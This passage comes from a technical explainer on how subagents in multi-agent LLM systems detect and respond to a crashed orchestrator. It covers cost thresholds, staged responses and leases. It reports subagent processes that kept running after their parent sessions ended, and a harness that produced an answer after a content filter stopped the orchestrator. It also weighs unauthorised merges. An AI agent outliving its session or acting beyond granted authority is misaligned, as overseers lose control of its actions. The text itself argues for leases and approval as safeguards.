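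An idempotency key can solve this problem. It is an identifier attached to a request so that the service can recognise and ignore repeats. When Li let agents attach a key to any action that changed something, they did so 98% of the time, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The subagent in the running example could attach the job's identifier to its merge request, so that the repository would accept only one merge for that job. This would make some false suspicions much less harmful, though it wouldn't make suspicions more accurate.

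Acting without authority can do more damage. While the subagent waits, the orchestrator may tell another subagent to rewrite the function that the tested change depends on. Merging the change then could break the other subagent's work without either of them knowing about the conflict.

A program that correctly detects an orchestrator's failure still doesn't gain the orchestrator's authority. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of those 26, the program running the experiment then produced a final answer that had not come from any agent. The existing labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator,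 so the substitution also made the real cause harder to find.

### What missed detection costs

A subagent that fails to notice a crash may waste computing time, hold on to resources that others need, or keep following outdated instructions.

SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)* summarises a report from Claude Code's issue tracker that subagent processes kept running, and used more and more memory, after their parent session had crashed, timed out or exited normally. A related complaint, *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), describes subagents that stayed in memory after finishing their work, until the computer ran out of memory and crashed. The same subagents exited properly in the Mac's own terminal, so Cursor's staff suspected a fault in how their terminal managed processes.

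Orphaned processes can also prevent recovery. According to *Reload Window does not terminate extension child processes (Claude Code hangs)*, up to three old Claude processes survived when the user reloaded the editor window, together holding about 3.3 GB of memory. The new session hung with nowhere to type, and the user had to kill the old processes before resuming the conversation. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, test runs that an agent had started kept using a lot of processing power after the user closed the editor.

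These reports show that processes survived, but not that the subagents were still calling a language model. An idle subagent uses memory but no tokens, so it usually costs less than one that keeps working on an abandoned job.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows what can happen when instructions stop arriving. The experiment covered more than 29,000 runs, with three language models and three ways of arranging the agents. The researchers interfered with messages between agents in most runs and left the rest undisturbed for comparison. In some runs, they dropped a request telling a worker what to do next. They did not test the loss of the initial assignment, because the agents might then never have started working together.

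The effect of a lost request depended on whether the task gave the agents another chance. Between 55% and 95% of runs still succeeded on website administration tasks, which involve repeated steps, with the rate depending on the model and the arrangement. None succeeded on forum, programming or office tasks. These figures cover only tasks that succeeded without interference.

One arrangement had a second route for a worker's results to reach the agent that made the final decision. This route rescued most runs in which the results were lost on the main route, but made almost no difference when the request was lost, because the worker then had no results to send. A second route for requests might have helped more.

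Failures caused by lost requests were easy to notice. Only 2.3% gave no immediate sign of trouble, compared with 76.2% of failures caused by messages that were partly missing but still readable. No orchestrator crashed in this experiment, but the result suggests that an instruction cut off halfway could be more dangerous than silence. A subagent should therefore check that an instruction is complete before following it.

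### When a suspicion justifies acting

Suppose a subagent is considering a step that would be right if the orchestrator had crashed and wrong if it were still running. Let p be the probability of a crash. C_false is the extra cost of taking the step while the orchestrator is running, and C_missed is the extra cost of not taking it after a crash. The expected costs are then:

- **If the subagent acts:** (1 − p) × C_false
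- **If it does not act:** p × C_missed

Acting is cheaper when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which can be rearranged as:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If false suspicion and missed detection are equally harmful, the subagent should act once a crash is more likely than not. If false suspicion does 99 times as much harm, the subagent should wait until the probability of a crash exceeds 99%.

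The next table applies the rule to three steps from the running example. The figures for people's lost time, in minutes, are invented. The last column assumes regular heartbeats and one crash per 100 hours.

| Step | C_false | C_missed | Threshold | Silence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 | 20 | 5% | 16.5 seconds |
| Save the work and exit | 10 | 30 | 25% | 17.5 seconds |
| Merge | 1,980 | 20 | 99% | 20 seconds |

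Pausing requires little suspicion because the subagent can resume at the next heartbeat with little time lost. Exiting requires more because someone has to restart the job if the orchestrator was still running. Saving takes seconds and does no harm, so the subagent should save after every important result, whether or not it suspects a crash.

According to the last row, the subagent should merge its change after only 20 seconds of silence, even though the table assumes that a wrong merge wastes 33 hours of work. This is bad advice for several reasons.

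The 99% probability of a crash depends on the rarest gaps, which the subagent knows least about. If one gap in a hundred lasts over a minute, the true probability is 0.3%, and the subagent would almost certainly merge while the orchestrator was still running. An error in P_later also affects the decision to pause, but an unnecessary pause does little damage.

The calculation also assumes that merging is right if the orchestrator has crashed, but the change is still unapproved after a crash. A restarted orchestrator or a person might reject it, and by then it could have reached users. C_missed is the harm from waiting after a crash minus the harm from merging after a crash. If an unapproved merge is worse than a delay even after a crash, C_missed is negative. Even certainty that the orchestrator has crashed can't then justify the merge, so such a step shouldn't depend on suspicion of a crash.

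An orchestrator can avoid this difficulty by telling the subagent in advance that it may merge if it gets no reply within ten minutes. The subagent then doesn't have to decide whether the orchestrator has crashed.

Finally, the rule compares only acting now with not acting, but the subagent could also wait and decide later. With regular heartbeats, two more seconds of silence raise the probability of a crash from 47% to 99%, while a late heartbeat could show that the orchestrator is still running. The subagent loses little by pausing early, because it can still take any other action afterwards. A merge may be impossible to undo completely, so it is worth waiting for better evidence before merging when the delay would do little harm.

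### Several thresholds instead of one

Because different steps have different costs, a subagent doesn't need a single point at which it decides that the orchestrator is dead. Hayashibara and colleagues give an example with a master process that monitors its workers and responds to a silent one in stages:

1. At a low suspicion level, the master flags the worker and temporarily stops sending it new jobs.
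2. At a moderate level, it cancels the worker's unfinished jobs and gives them to others.
3. At a high level, it removes the worker from its list and releases the worker's resources.

A subagent could respond to a silent orchestrator in a similar way. It would first stop starting new work and ask a supervisor for information. If the silence continued, it would write a handover note and release any locks it could safely give up. It would exit only if its suspicion rose further, and it would not merge anything at any of these stages. If a heartbeat arrived before it exited, the subagent would resume and tell the orchestrator which steps it had taken.

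The levels should be set as crash probabilities, not seconds, where the harness has enough data to estimate them. With regular heartbeats, the pause and the exit in the table above are only a second apart. If one gap in a hundred lasts over a minute, even 50 seconds of silence isn't enough to justify a pause. If a designer set the levels in seconds based on regular heartbeats, the subagent would go through every stage during an ordinary tool call.

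### Leases

A subagent with a lease doesn't need to determine whether the orchestrator has crashed. A lease is a permission that expires at a stated time unless someone renews it, so the subagent only has to check its own clock to see whether the permission has expired. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server.

Suppose the orchestrator gives a subagent the exclusive right to change a branch of the code for ten minutes. The procedure works like this:

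1. The subagent notes the time on its own clock and asks for a lease.
2. The orchestrator receives the request, starts its own ten-minute timer and sends the lease.
3. When the lease arrives, the subagent counts the ten minutes from the time it noted in step 1.
4. It asks for a renewal before the time is up. If no renewal arrives, it stops changing the branch.
5. The orchestrator gives the branch to another agent only after its own timer has run out.

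The subagent counts the lease time from when it sent its request because it doesn't know how long the lease took to arrive. A slow message can then only shorten the time it has to work, so no limit on message delay is necessary.

The clocks do need a limit on drift, meaning how much faster or slower than real time they can run. If each clock may be wrong by a fraction ρ, the subagent must stop once its own clock has counted

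L × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where L is the length of the lease. If each clock can gain or lose at most one second in a thousand, the subagent should stop about 1.2 seconds before the end of a ten-minute lease. A lease that names a time of day, such as 12:10, also requires the two clocks to show nearly the same time.

The clock that times a lease must keep running while the subagent is suspended. When a subagent judges a timeout, it can reasonably exclude periods when it couldn't run, but doing this with a lease would be dangerous. If the machine sleeps for an hour and its clock stops, the subagent may resume with five minutes apparently left on its lease, even though another agent took over long ago.

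Even if the subagent has a good clock, its lease can expire after it sends a request but before the request takes effect. The subagent might check its lease two seconds before it expires and then send a merge request that the repository processes a minute later. In Li's simulated services, some requests took effect up to two hours after the agent sent them. The system that carries out the action therefore also has to check the lease when it does so.

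The devices in *HearthNet* check leases this way. Each lease also names the manager agent that holds it, the device, and the permitted operation with its limits, so a device can reject a command that the lease doesn't cover. In the prototype, 95% of these checks took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, which adds almost nothing to the seconds each model call takes.

A lease can also reduce the harm from missed detection. If the harness had given each Claude Code subagent a lease and stopped the subagent when its parent no longer renewed it, the processes left behind by crashed sessions would have ended automatically. Ordinary code should enforce the lease, because a subagent stuck in a long call can't stop itself on time. The harness should also allow time to finish or undo any operation that would be unsafe to leave half done.

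The main disadvantage of a lease is that it expires even when the orchestrator is only slow. Suppose each heartbeat renews a 60-second lease, and 80 times a day a tool call causes a 90-second gap between heartbeats. Each time, the subagent has to stop for about 30 seconds, which adds up to 40 minutes of lost work a day if it is always busy. A 100-second lease would avoid these interruptions. But after a real crash, the subagent could keep working unsupervised for up to 100 seconds, and a replacement orchestrator would have to wait just as long before it could safely reassign the branch.

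The designer therefore still has to weigh short leases against long ones, much as with timeouts. If the orchestrator is waiting overnight for a person's approval, either lease will run out and the subagent will do nothing until morning. When the orchestrator returns, it has to issue a new lease, and the subagent has to check whether the code has changed before continuing.
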